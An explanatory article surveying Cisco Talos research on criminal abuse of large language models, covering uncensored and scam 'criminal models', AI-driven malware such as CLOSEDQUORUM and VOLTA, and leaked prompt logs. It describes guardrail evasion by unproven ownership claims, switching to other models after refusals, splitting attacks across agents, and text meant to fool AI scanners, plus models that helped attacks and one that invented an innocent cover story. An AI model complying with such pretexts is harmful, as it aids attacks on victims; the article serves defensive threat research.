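# Cisco Talos research on cybercriminal abuse of large language models

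## Cisco Talos, its reports and the terms they use

Cisco Talos is the threat intelligence unit of Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment. Threat intelligence means finding out who attacks computer systems, with what tools and why, so that defenders can prepare. Since June 2025, Talos has published a series of reports on how criminals use large language models (LLMs), the type of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The reports cover models that lack protections against misuse, chatbots marketed to criminals, ordinary commercial models that criminals manipulate into helping them, and malware (malicious software) that queries a model while running.

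The unit's main job is to protect Cisco's customers. Talos builds the detection logic that Cisco's products use to recognize and block attacks (Largent, 2026, *Talos and the Evolving Threat Landscape*). Its staff also study attackers and their tools, look for unknown software flaws, and run an incident response service, which helps organizations deal with break-ins. They cooperate with law enforcement and national security agencies, and share findings through a blog, customer bulletins and exchanges with other companies.

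Largent said Talos sees more than 886 billion security events a day, from over 46 million devices in 193 countries. These are the company's own figures. Most of this data is of little use for studying LLMs, so Talos has had to use other sources for its reports on AI. An email filter, for example, can record that a fraudulent message arrived, but it usually cannot establish whether a person or a model wrote it.

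### The basic terms

An LLM is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to answer requests, called prompts, in language or code. Developers of the leading models try to keep them from helping with harm. In its June 2025 survey of criminal uses, Cisco Talos distinguished two layers of protection. Alignment training, done during the model's development, shapes its answers to fit human values, which includes refusing harmful requests. Guardrails, as the survey used the word, are additional checks that run while someone is using the model.

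In an example from Talos, a user asks ChatGPT to write a phishing email, a message that poses as a bank or another trusted sender to trick the reader into giving up a password. ChatGPT answers, "Sorry, I can't assist with that."

An outside observer cannot tell which layer produced that refusal, and Talos has since stopped distinguishing between the two. *Keep going bro youve got this*, Cisco Talos' study of criminals' chat records, uses "guardrails" for refusals in general. Talos used the word just as broadly in a September 2026 newsletter about models that refuse defenders' legitimate requests. The broad sense suits the later reports better, because a chat record shows whether a model refused or complied but seldom why.

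A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its training and guardrails should make it refuse. If the user in the example reworded the request until ChatGPT wrote the phishing email, the reworded request would be a jailbreak. A jailbreak doesn't change the model. Developers can respond with stronger protections, and attackers look for new inputs, which Talos described as an arms race.

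An uncensored model has no refusals to get around, either because it never had refusal training or because somebody removed that training afterward. Removing it generally requires access to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Uncensored models are therefore usually open-weight, meaning the developer has published the parameters and anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own computer. One of the survey's examples is a variant of Meta's Llama 2.

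Owning an uncensored model is not in itself a sign of crime. Security researchers want models that will discuss attacks, and much of their work is dual use, meaning it is useful to both defenders and attackers. Someone who searches a program for flaws may intend to report or exploit them, and the prompts can look the same either way.

A "criminal model" is a chatbot or model, such as WormGPT or FraudGPT, that a seller advertises to criminals, whether or not it works. The seller may have trained a model, may be passing customers' prompts to someone else's model, or may have nothing to sell.

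The newer reports also rely on two terms from everyday AI use, "prompt log" and "AI agent". A prompt log is the record of requests and replies that an AI application leaves on the user's computer. Talos names Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini among the applications that leave one. Programmers use these applications as AI agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can carry out a series of actions. An agent can read a file, change it, run a command, check the result and try again. Its log can therefore include the commands it ran and their results, as well as the conversation.

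*Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) introduced the term "AI-integrated malware" for malware that uses, targets or exploits AI systems. The term covers both a program that queries a model for its next step and one that only steals the credentials for somebody's AI account. Command and control, or C2, is an older term for the channel through which an attacker sends instructions to installed malware.

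### The main reports

Eight publications make up the core of the series. Three concern UAT-10147, Talos's label for a Chinese-speaking cybercrime group. The August 2026 Cisco Talos newsletter *Is cyber missing the marque* describes the group as recently discovered.

- June 2025: Cisco Talos asked which kinds of model criminals turn to when ordinary ones refuse, and what they want the models for.
- August 4, 2026: Cisco Talos asked what criminals' prompt logs reveal about the way they work with AI, and whether guardrails hinder them.
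- August 20, 2026: Joey Chen, in a post that ReversingLabs later summarized, asked how UAT-10147 uses AI agents in its attacks on web servers.
- August 20, 2026: Chen (2026), in *UAT-10147 deploys SPECTRE*, asked what malware and other tools the group uses, and whether AI helped to write any of them.
- September 22, 2026: Fetterman, in the post on CAIRN, a research toolkit, asked how analysts can find AI-integrated malware without opening every file.
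- September 22, 2026: Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, asked how far a piece of malware called CLOSEDQUORUM can run an attack with no person directing it.
- October 31, 2026: Fetterman (2026), in *Appraisal by AI*, asked what use VOLTA, a program that steals passwords and personal data, makes of a language model after the theft.
- December 3, 2026: Chen (2026), in *Countering AI with AI*, asked how UAT-10147 chose its targets and changed its approach, and which of its attempts succeeded.

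Talos's interest in the subject may somewhat predate the June 2025 survey. TAO Daily's *Cisco Warns*, an undated article about Cisco's *State of AI Security 2025*, mentions Talos in a passage on malicious models for sale. This is weak evidence of earlier work, so the survey remains the natural starting point. Cisco Talos made it the main item of a newsletter in late June, warning that LLMs were making attacks easier for people with little skill.

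More than a year passed between the survey and the study of prompt logs, and the subject changed in that time. The survey is mostly about chatbots that produce text and code on request. By February 2026, Largent was telling audiences that agents gave attackers "both technical advice and active operational support". Most of the reports from August 2026 onward are about agents or malware with a model built into it.

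### Where the evidence comes from

For the 2025 survey, Talos researchers looked at sellers' sites on the dark web, the part of the internet that people can reach only with special software, and at advertisements and discussions on Dread, a hacking forum. This material is easy to collect but hard to trust, because a seller's list of features is good evidence of what the seller thinks criminals will pay for, but not of what the product can do.

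One way to check is to approach the seller, as Talos did for the survey when it contacted the developer of FraudGPT over the messaging service Telegram and asked for access. The unit has staff who specialize in such contacts. One of them, Azim Khodjibaev, develops false identities for research on criminal forums and talks to criminals directly, according to the Cisco Talos newsletter of September 2026. He once ran eight personas at the same time, some of which were talking to each other. Talos credits this work with helping to identify prolific criminals, but it does not connect Khodjibaev with the FraudGPT inquiry.

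Talos also searches malware collections, using a method called CAIRN. Fetterman observed that malware that uses a model has to carry certain things, such as the text of its prompts or the internet address of the company that runs the model. CAIRN looks for these traces in a file's metadata: text that other tools have already extracted from the file, notes on its behavior in an isolated test environment, and the labels that antivirus programs have given it. Analysts don't have to download or run the malware, so they can search many files quickly. Talos found both CLOSEDQUORUM and VOLTA this way.

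CAIRN grades what it finds on three levels. At the lowest level, the file contains traces of AI, which could be true of any harmless program that uses a chatbot. At the middle level, a combination of traces suggests that the program uses AI operationally. At the highest level, the traces match a malware family that Talos has already confirmed. CAIRN can miss malware that a criminal had a model write, because the metadata may contain no traces of AI if the finished program never contacts or mentions a model.

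Talos obtained the prompt logs because hackers had accidentally exposed the files online, as Axios reported in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Attackers sometimes leave behind agent configurations too, as Cisco Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* mentions. These files can contain an operator's standing instructions to the agent. They matter because the logs are incomplete. For one of the operators in its study, Cisco Talos recovered no conversation and had to work from the instructions, the finished tools and their output.

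Logs exposed by accident give an unusually direct view of criminals at work, but they are a poor sample because everyone in the collection made a mistake that more careful people would have avoided. The logs can establish that certain things happen, but not how common they are or what the most disciplined groups do.

UAT-10147 made a similar but larger mistake by leaving a whole server open. Chen analyzed 6,360 files from it, about 15 gigabytes, including target lists, attack scripts, password lists and logs of the scripts' runs. This was too much to read closely, so Talos first used conventional programs to inventory the files, put their timestamps in order and separate confirmed events from unconfirmed findings by scanning tools. This reduced the material to a structured summary of about one megabyte. Researchers then used an LLM to help match scripts with their logs and build timelines,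 and checked its results against the original files.

Chen acknowledged the risk of using a language model to investigate the use of language models. The model did well at summarizing files and explaining why an attack had failed, but its judgments about the group's intentions, or about whether AI had written a given file, needed much more human review. Talos's account of what the group's scripts did is therefore more trustworthy than its estimates of how many of them a model wrote.

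Talos's incident response cases provide a little more information. *IR Trends Q1 2026*, Talos's quarterly review of such cases, describes an attack that used a phishing page built on Softr, a service for making websites. Talos noted that a user could create a similar page with a few AI prompts and no code. This does not establish that the attacker used AI. Investigators see the finished page and, unless they find the attacker's own files, can often only infer how it was made.

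### Tools and records

The reports rest on two kinds of evidence, and most disagreements about what Talos has shown depend on which kind is at issue. A tool made for crime is evidence of intent and design. If a program contains instructions for a model to help with a theft, its author evidently wanted that help and worked out a way to ask for it. This doesn't establish that anyone ever ran the program against a victim. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026), for example, reported that there was no confirmation that CLOSEDQUORUM had been used in a real attack.

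Tools also differ in how well analysts can check what they do. An analyst who has a malware sample can examine what the code would do, but one who has only an advertisement must rely on the seller's claims.

A record of an operation, such as a prompt log or the output of an attack script, is evidence of use because it shows that someone typed a request or ran a script and got output back. It does not always show the result of the operation. From one prompt log, Cisco Talos could confirm that a model had drafted a series of campaign emails, but not that the operator ever sent them. Chen likewise separated the successful actions on the UAT-10147 server from attempts with no confirmed result.

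The same find can contain both tools and records of their use. An attack script on the UAT-10147 server, by itself, shows what the group was equipped to try. When Talos could match the script to a log of its execution, it had a record that the group had tried the attack and, in some cases, that the target had withstood it.

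## Tools made for criminals: advertisements, a failed purchase and malware samples

Leading commercial chatbots often refuse requests for phishing emails. In its June 2025 survey, Cisco Talos described criminals getting around this by running uncensored models, paying for models made for criminals, or jailbreaking commercial ones. Talos studied the first two kinds of model by downloading them, reading about them or trying to buy them.

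### Uncensored models

Uncensored models are easy to find. Ollama, a free program that runs models on the user's own computer, offers several, including Llama 2 Uncensored. Talos asked that model for a phishing email and published the result. ChatGPT had refused the same kind of request. The example shows that the model complies with such requests, but it doesn't show whether the email would have fooled anyone.

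Talos found another uncensored model, OnionGPT, advertised on the hacking forum Dread. A third, WhiteRabbitNeo, is presented by its makers as a model for security teams, suited to both attack and defense. Talos found that it readily wrote phishing emails and attack tools, and called it popular among criminals but gave no figures on how many use it.

The main drawback of uncensored models is the hardware they need. Larger models generally give better answers but require more computing power, which people who run a model themselves have to supply. Talos judged that this limited the models' value to criminals. It gave no figures, but the memory needed can be roughly estimated for Llama 2, which Meta released in sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, the smallest version needs about 14 gigabytes and the largest about 140, far more than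 an ordinary PC has. Compression reduces these amounts but makes the answers somewhat worse.

That judgment may be out of date. In an undated account of a dark web discussion, the security company Cyberoo listed newer uncensored models, including versions of Qwen 3.6 and GLM-5, alongside commercial ones such as Claude and Gemini. The participants had moved from looking for a single best model to using different models for different tasks, such as breaking a problem into steps. If criminals work this way, an uncensored model could be useful for the parts that other models refuse, even if it doesn't match the leading commercial ones.

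### FraudGPT

The five criminal models named in the survey were GhostGPT, WormGPT, DarkGPT, DarkestGPT and FraudGPT. DarkestGPT's price started at 0.0015 bitcoin a month, roughly $160 at the time.

FraudGPT's dark web page listed 25 features. An LLM could plausibly do some of them, such as writing malicious code or scam letters. Others are services that criminals can sell without any AI, including web hosting and a checker for stolen card numbers. The list is also padded with repeats. The card checker appears twice, and fake web pages appear in at least three entries.

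Talos researchers tried to get access to FraudGPT by contacting its developer on Telegram, who used the name CanadianKingpin12. After considerable negotiation, the developer gave them a username and password for the site, but the credentials did not work. CanadianKingpin12 then asked them for cryptocurrency to buy a "crack", a tool to bypass the site's login page.

Talos concluded that there was no working product and that the seller was just taking customers' money. Several other people who had tried to buy access confirmed that CanadianKingpin12 had cheated them. Their accounts make the finding much stronger than one failed login would have. The finding still covers only one seller, and Talos did not report trying to buy the other four models.

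The episode also weakens Talos's account of what criminals use LLMs for, which relied largely on the features that sellers advertised. Talos sorted these features into programming, content creation and research, which were the three most common uses of Claude in a December 2024 report by Claude's maker, Anthropic. Talos concluded that criminals use LLMs for mostly the same tasks as everyone else.

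In this comparison, Anthropic categorized real conversations, while Talos categorized sales claims, many of them for FraudGPT, a product that did not exist. Nobody can have used it to write ransomware, so its advertisement is at most evidence of demand.

The survey contains a little evidence that doesn't come from sellers. Users on Dread discussed connecting a model to Nmap, a program that maps the computers on a network, and having the model summarize the results. These discussions are closer to real use than advertisements are, though people on forums also talk about things they never do. The conclusion about ordinary tasks may well be right, but it needed support from records of criminals at work, which Talos did not publish until its prompt-log study of August 2026.

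### WormGPT and its successors

FraudGPT followed a better-known product, WormGPT, which appeared on criminal forums in mid-2023. WormGPT's seller said it was based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. That July, the email security company SlashNext tried it and got it to write a persuasive email pressuring an employee to pay a fake invoice. The original WormGPT could therefore generate text, unlike FraudGPT, which was only a login page. WormGPT's developer closed it within weeks, after press attention.

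Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after the original product ended. In 2025 the network security company Cato Networks examined newer chatbots sold as WormGPT and found that they ran on Grok, the commercial model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The sellers had added their own instructions and a criminal brand name to these existing models.

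*How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, an undated article by the security company Intezer, describes the wider market similarly. It says WormGPT, GhostGPT and two newer products, KawaiiGPT and Xanthorox, are either modified open-weight models or jailbroken commercial ones. Intezer considers them good enough for phishing text and simple malware but well below the leading commercial models.

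Cato's findings qualify the survey's statement that some criminals had "developed their own LLMs", because the products in the cases it examined are better understood as access to existing models that were already jailbroken. Defenders can disable a chatbot that depends on a commercial model if the provider finds and closes the account, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that a seller has already downloaded.

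Sophos, a British security company, studied discussions on criminal forums in 2023 and found widespread scepticism among potential customers, including suspicions that products like WormGPT were scams. Much of that scepticism remained when Sophos looked again in early 2025. Sophos also found that the least experienced users, who had the most to gain from AI-written malware, often could not get past a model's refusals or understand the errors in the code they received. AI agents, which can test and correct their own code, have since removed part of that obstacle.

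### How CAIRN finds malware

Analysts can check a malware sample more easily than an advertisement, but first they have to find the few samples that use AI. Talos finds them with CAIRN (Cognitive Artifact Intelligence Research Network), a method that searches file metadata for traces of AI, which Fetterman calls "cognitive artifacts".

The search begins with up to 24 filters, each for a different kind of trace. One looks for signs that a program runs a model on the infected computer itself. Another looks for text that some attackers put in their files to try to persuade AI security scanners that the files are harmless. CAIRN also grades the matches, groups similar files together and draws a graph of what they have in common, such as the person who submitted them or the AI provider they contact. An analyst can then start from one suspicious file and look for related ones.

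Markovic (2026), in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, reported that Talos applied the method to malware going back to July 2025. That month, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LAMEHUG, the earliest known AI-integrated malware found in real use. Through the search, Talos also traced one trick for misleading AI scanners to an instructor who teaches red teaming, the practice of attacking systems with permission to test them. The text used in the trick appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed criminal use.

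Fetterman cautioned that the matches in CAIRN may range from experiments to sophisticated active campaigns, so the number of matches can't be used to count criminal operations.

Talos's CAIRN, which finds malware, is easy to confuse with Cairn, an unrelated open-source framework for running AI agents. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) described how attackers used that framework to break into organizations. Unit 42 is the threat intelligence unit of Palo Alto Networks, a competitor of Cisco.

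### CLOSEDQUORUM

The first discovery that Talos published from CAIRN was CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows implant designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. An implant is malware that stays on a victim's computer and acts there. Ordinary implants get their commands through a command-and-control (C2) server that the attacker runs. CLOSEDQUORUM instead uses up to four commercial models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, to decide what to do next.

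The malware limits the models to a fixed list of actions. As Decipher reported, "steal" starts three data-theft functions at once, "inject" hides malicious code inside another running program, and "persist" sets the malware up to remain on the computer. A fourth option, "move", had no code behind it in the sample Talos analyzed. The malware queries the models one after another and carries out the action with the most votes. Markovic explained that it breaks ties by following DeepSeek first, then Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini.

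An invented example with three rounds of voting shows how this works:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | persist | persist | no answer |
| Qwen | steal | steal | inject |
| Mistral | steal | steal | steal |
| Gemini | refuses | persist | no answer |
| **Action taken** | **steal** | **persist** | **inject** |

In round 1, "steal" wins by two votes to one, and Gemini's refusal doesn't change the result. Round 2 is a two-two tie, so the malware uses DeepSeek's choice. In round 3, only two models answer, and they disagree. DeepSeek isn't one of them, so the malware uses Qwen's choice. If all four models fail to answer, the malware waits and tries again.

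The vote makes the malware less dependent on any one company, because a single provider's guardrails cannot stop it as long as another model answers. Fetterman listed several weaknesses in comments that Decipher quoted. Providers can refuse requests or limit their number, models can return answers in the wrong format, and the way the malware breaks ties is predictable. Defenders can also look for programs that contact several AI companies while tampering with other programs on the same computer, because few legitimate programs do both.

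Fetterman called the design "fully autonomous" C2 and saw it as shifting effort from the attacker to the machine. He pointed out that the malware, unlike an attacker, does not have to sleep, but the same is true of a conventional program that steals, injects and persists in a fixed order. With only three working options, the models have little room to improve on such a program. They might time each step better, but nobody has shown that they do.

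Talos confirmed how CLOSEDQUORUM's voting works by examining its code, and development versions showed that the author could insert real account credentials when building the program. The version in public circulation, however, had only placeholders for the AI service keys and a dummy address for sending out messages. Without valid keys, the malware cannot get answers from the models, so Talos never saw the whole process run. It also had no confirmation that anyone had used the malware against a victim.

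Some evidence about the author comes from traces in the file, which led Talos to posts on criminal forums about carding, the trade in stolen payment cards, dating back to 2025. This makes it less likely that the malware was purely an academic experiment, but it doesn't establish that it was ever ready for use. A month later, *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) made a stronger claim about a different AI-integrated C2 framework, saying that Talos had observed it "in the wild". Talos has not been able to say the same of CLOSEDQUORUM.

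### VOLTA

VOLTA is an infostealer, a type of malware that copies valuable data from a computer and sends it to a criminal. Talos first saw the sample on October 11, 2026, according to *Infostealer VOLTA lässt Claude Beute bewerten* (Cornelißen, 2026).

VOLTA's thefts are mostly conventional. It takes saved passwords, payment cards, recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets, and the session data that keeps people logged in to their accounts. It then uses those sessions to collect more information about the victim. For example, it searches the victim's Gmail for purchase receipts that confirm a home address, and retrieves their food delivery orders.

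After stealing a victim's data, VOLTA sends it to a language model and requests a report on the victim. The model rates the victim's assets as low, medium or high value based on how easily a criminal could turn them into money, and assesses how careful the victim is about security. It also looks for connections between separate details, such as the victim's university and choice of passwords. Davison (2026) notes in *New AI-powered infostealer ranks victims by the value of their stolen data* that attackers previously had to do this work themselves.

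In the process that Fetterman described, the model ranks the assets of one victim at a time, although Davison's headline refers to ranking victims and Talos's own title mentions "victim prioritization". A criminal with reports on many victims could compare them and decide whom to pursue first. Another product, Dolphin X, appears to make this comparison itself. According to TechRadar's *This devious malware scans over 300 apps to build an AI profile*, the malware is sold from $80 a month and has an AI feature that ranks infected victims and sends the attacker daily summaries.

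By default, VOLTA sends its request to Claude Opus 4.6. If it detects signs of a refusal in the reply, it tries Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and then Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fetterman inferred that VOLTA's author expected refusals. This inference is strong because a programmer worried only about technical failures would have no reason to check the wording of a reply. The check does not show how often Claude refuses, or whether the other two models are more willing to comply.

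Even three refusals would not protect the victim's data, because VOLTA collects the passwords before it contacts any model. Fetterman described the AI component as an optional layer on a mature infostealer. Here, guardrails can at most prevent the criminal from getting the analysis.

VOLTA also seems to be a commercial product. Some settings, including the Telegram channel that receives the stolen data, are blanks that someone fills in when building each copy. According to *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data* (Markovic, 2026), Fetterman inferred from this that the malware's author sells access and builds a custom version for each buyer. It is unclear how many buyers there are, if any.

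The number of victims is also unknown. Investigators sometimes estimate how far malware has spread by counting the infected computers that contact the attacker's server. VOLTA has no such server; it works entirely through other companies' services and deletes itself afterward. Davison noted that this leaves no central point from which to count infections or shut the operation down.

### What a sample leaves open

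CLOSEDQUORUM and VOLTA both use a language model for a specific task, and both are designed to handle the possibility that a model will refuse it. But an AI feature can make a program seem to depend on AI more than it does. Unit 42 analyzed an infostealer that prompts an OpenAI model for the names of techniques for avoiding detection, according to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev. The program records the names but never carries out the techniques. A search for traces of AI would find this malware, and a seller could truthfully advertise it as using AI, but removing the feature would make little difference to a victim.

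Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) uses a different method to study how common such tools are. The foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet for security problems, looks every day for publicly reachable installations of 15 AI attack frameworks, including the Cairn framework that Unit 42 described. On November 23, 2026, it found about 4,200. Some may belong to security teams testing their own systems, so the total is not a count of criminals. But over two weeks in November, Shadowserver's honeypots, decoy computers that attract attackers, received traffic from more than 80 internet addresses that were running such frameworks.

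## Records of criminals using AI: prompt logs and an exposed server

For its August 2026 study, Cisco Talos collected prompt logs, project files and agent instructions from computers running Claude Code, Codex and similar tools. Unlike malware samples, the prompt logs show how criminals work. Talos sorted the activity into three groups: writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations, and searching for vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers exploit.

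Most of the models were closed, according to Axios, meaning they are available only through the companies that own them. Many of the people in the logs were using the same products as ordinary programmers, whereas much of the 2025 survey was about uncensored and criminal models.

Talos called its collection significant but did not say how many logs or operators it contained, so readers cannot calculate a rate from its statement that "most" operators got models to comply.

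### Five operators

One operator, who knew little about programming, wanted a tool for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which use many devices at once to overwhelm a target with traffic. The operator claimed to be testing protections on a home network, and after some discussion the model wrote a basic tool. Later requests for repairs revealed that the devices were nearly 2,000 Android TVs, which the operator already seemed to control. The model then repeatedly refused to help. Talos did not report any attack made with the tool.

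A second operator, who knew the bulk email business well, used a model to do most of the development on a mailing platform. The platform sent real messages to old addresses to find out which still worked, and it could hold tens of millions of records. The model's early responses included the objection that many recipients had no connection to the sender. The operator replied that they were former users of his own social site, and the objection did not continue. The model's responses also included a made-up, innocent explanation for file names that suggested the recipients were other companies' customers.

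The platform worked badly. Its messages failed a standard check of the sender's identity throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began limiting them. Much of the model's work was repairing faults it had introduced.

The third case is a credential harvester, a system for collecting passwords and access keys in bulk. Its operator, probably a French speaker, used AI to turn published research on a known flaw into an automated process. The target list had 9,180 hosts (computers reachable over the internet), and the files held output from 54 of them, or about 0.6%. Still, the operator's notes recorded 138 working email configurations and 239 keys for two bulk-mail services. Even a few break-ins can be valuable, because criminals can use access to email services to send more fraudulent mail.

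A Spanish-speaking operator built an agent to attack small applications inside Telegram, many of which handle cryptocurrency. When one model refused, the operator switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case the agent copied a database of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records. It also prepared a withdrawal, though Talos did not say that any money moved.

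The fifth operator, a Brazilian Portuguese speaker, described the work as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Over 64 sessions, the model ran more than 500 commands. It also turned a demonstration of a login weakness into a password-guessing tool, which tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login.

In a sixth case, an investigator could easily overstate AI's role. A Turkish-speaking operator had hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, with as many as 582 connected at once, and had received payments. The operator used AI tools throughout the servers, but the recovered conversations contain no evidence that these tools helped create or deploy the mining tools. The conversations cover routine server administration and plans for a team of AI workers, but Talos found no evidence that the operator ever got the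 team running.

Little of the activity in these cases is phishing, a standard example of criminal AI use in 2025. The clearest request for it came from the Brazilian operator, who wanted a fake human resources form for collecting passwords, and the model refused. The bulk mailer's messages came close to phishing, which the model flagged before changing its assessment. Neither these cases nor the Softr case from Talos's incident response work shows how often criminals use AI to write the phishing messages that reach victims.

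### How much guardrails helped

Talos concluded that guardrails gave little protection. The logs contained nothing as sophisticated as the jailbreaks listed in the 2025 survey, which included coded text and role-play. Operators often just claimed, without proof, that they owned the target or had permission to attack it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) had already described attackers using similarly simple pretexts.

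The same logs contain firm refusals. One model refused to run an attack program against a live website for the Brazilian operator without written authorization. Another told a would-be vulnerability researcher that it would check for certain flaws but would not change anything on a company's working systems, whatever the purpose. But the refusals were inconsistent, and in other conversations the Brazilian operator's brief claims of ownership were enough to start password attacks.

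Refusals also slowed the operators down, which Talos's conclusion tends to understate. The owner of the Android TVs had to argue for further repairs, and the Telegram operator spent a long time trying to persuade the first model before giving up on it. Someone stopped by a refusal at the first request would leave a short log and no criminal project for Talos to describe. Talos was therefore more likely to find cases where guardrails failed than cases where they worked.

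Talos said the failures occurred "across the board", but its case descriptions mostly do not identify the model involved. Tests by another Cisco team suggest that failure rates vary widely between models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the team attacked 15 closed models from five companies. Single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the range rose to between 7.9% and 88.3%. The bulk mailer's case fits this pattern, since the model's answers became unsound only after the first one.

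### The dual-use problem

Models usually cannot check who owns a server, so they have trouble telling authorized tests from attacks. Talos had similar trouble when it read the logs.

One set of files appeared to belong to a legitimate researcher in a bug bounty program, in which an organization pays outsiders to report flaws. The researcher's instructions listed which systems could be tested and which were off limits. The researcher produced more than 40 documented findings, with a model doing most of the work. A model that refused all such work would also have stopped this researcher.

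A Chinese-speaking operator also gave a respectable explanation, saying the work was for a hacking contest. But the targets appeared to be live services, including surveillance cameras. The AI assistant took more than 4,200 actions and found recordings, some almost a day long, that the operator could watch without an account. An attempt to take over one of the servers failed.

The Brazilian operator is harder to classify, and Talos left open whether the work was authorized. Some of it took place on a test version of a website, and the files included a report attributed to a security company. But the operator also tried passwords on an address after acknowledging that it did not belong to the target. Some of the "adversaries" in the study may therefore be consultants who were careless about the limits of their contracts.

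Hephaestus, a toolkit for red teaming, is the most serious example. It can find a target, break in and establish lasting access without human direction during the attack. More than a dozen specialized agents share the work, following 15 written procedures. No agent has the whole objective, so its requests can look harmless to a guardrail that checks each one separately. Talos saw little or no sign of refusals and found that the operators had broken into several organizations, mainly in Southeast Asia.

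Responding more strictly to individual requests would not fully fix the weakness that Hephaestus exposes. A provider would have to recognize that many small tasks belong to one attack, then decide whether the attack was authorized. If the operators ran an uncensored model on their own computers, no provider would see the requests.

### What skill still adds

Talos found that an operator's existing skill largely determined what AI could do for them. Beginners could produce working malware but had trouble improving it. The owner of the Android TVs depended on the model for every repair. Another beginner kept asking for serious flaws without suggesting where to look, and grew frustrated with the results. Experts, by contrast, built systems such as Hephaestus or searched for large numbers of unknown flaws.

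The cases also suggest that AI makes up for some skills more than others. Talos rated the bulk mailer as an intermediate-to-advanced email operator but a novice-to-intermediate developer. It also rated the credential harvester and the cryptocurrency miner as better at running operations than at writing software. The model could write the bulk mailer's code, but the mailer had to recognize when something was wrong with it. The mailer knew how email providers treat suspicious senders and noticed when the platform's statistics made no sense.

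Talos judged the operators' skill from the same logs that showed how well their projects went, which weakens this finding because a failed project could itself make its operator look unskilled. A firmer test would need evidence of what the operators could do before they had AI. The mailer's case comes closest to providing this, because his own instructions show his knowledge of email separately from the code.

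### UAT-10147's attacks

UAT-10147's open server provides better evidence of results than most of the prompt logs. The group attacks government, media, technology and gaming organizations for money, according to ReversingLabs, and uses AI agents for more than help with scripts. Its tools include SPECTRE, an implant that Chen described in August 2026. SPECTRE runs on more than one operating system, steals credentials and can get around security software, none of which requires a language model.

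In December, Chen reported that the group's target lists and scans covered 656,857 systems, with much of the activity in the Asia-Pacific region. Talos counted 20,427 targets of high interest to the group. There was much less evidence that the group had successfully broken into systems or kept its access afterward.

The security news site ThreatRoundup reported in *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* that the group ran commands on 24 of 13,028 servers that used CyberPanel, a program for managing websites. That is a success rate of about 0.18%. The group also ran code on 18 Windows web servers. It used a published attack program, modified by AI, to get past the login of another hosting program on 19 more servers, and later confirmed that it controlled six of them. Software makers had already fixed all the flaws involved.

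A low rate doesn't show that AI was useless to the group. Two operations from the prompt-log study had rates of a similar size:

| Operation | Systems listed or tested | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAT-10147, CyberPanel servers | 13,028 | 24 | 0.18% |
| Credential harvester | 9,180 | 54 | 0.59% |
| Cryptocurrency miner, one type of file-sharing program | More than 8,800 | 68 | Just under 0.8% |

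The figures are not strictly comparable, because the operators used different methods and "success" ranges from a working login to stolen files. The miner's rate is the highest, although nothing links AI to the mining tools. Attacks on long lists of strangers' computers mostly fail, with or without AI, but they can still be profitable if each attempt costs almost nothing. Talos would need to know how UAT-10147 performed without AI to tell whether AI raised the group's success rate. ThreatRoundup's title is a fair description of the server, but it doesn't show whether AI made the attacks more successful.

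The group did worse when it concentrated on one target, a Vietnamese government server running ArcGIS, a program for maps and geographic data. It tried several kinds of attack. Talos confirmed that the group downloaded two data packages containing usernames, which it then used in attempts to guess passwords. The group also spent ten days trying to break a 512-bit encryption key and failed, despite having access to AI. Researchers first broke a key of that size in 1999, so the task was feasible with the right software and enough computing power.

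### Which files did AI write?

Talos judged that AI had helped to create 209 of the server's 6,360 files, or about 3.3%. This percentage is a poor measure of how much the group relied on AI, because the total includes password lists, target lists and logs, which nobody would need a model to write. Talos also found the characteristics of the other files mixed, inconclusive or possibly suggestive of AI, and did not conclude that people had written them.

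Chen used a language model for part of the investigation. Using a method from researchers at the Federal University of Campina Grande in Brazil, Chen divided this analysis into four kinds of task: describing what happened, explaining why, predicting what the group might do next and recommending a response. Talos separately ran the analysis code that the model wrote and graded each result as correct, incorrect, interrupted or producing a warning.

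Deciding whether a person or a model wrote a file needed closer human review than describing the file did. A tidy script with many comments may look like a model's work, but people write such scripts too, and models learned to program from people's code. UAT-10147 also had AI modify an attack program that a person had written, so the result was partly the work of each. A prompt log could show what the person and the model each did, but it is seldom possible to tell from the finished file alone.

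The count of 209 is an estimate and could be too high or too low by an unknown amount. The break-in counts do not depend on Talos's judgments about the authorship of the scripts.

### Google's parallel findings

Google's researchers made a similar discovery, an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent, but drew a more dramatic conclusion. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16, said in its subtitle that AI agents' part in attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". Matthews (2026) explained in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that exploit_agent studies software updates to learn which flaws they fix, then creates attacks on computers that have not installed them. It can attempt those attacks without a person directing each step.

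Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, described the operation as a first of its kind, but "fully automated" needs some qualification. Mancini's article *Google* (2026) in The Hill reports that Google placed the current threat at a stage where AI carries out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator involved. People evidently still take part in these operations, even if they don't choose every action.

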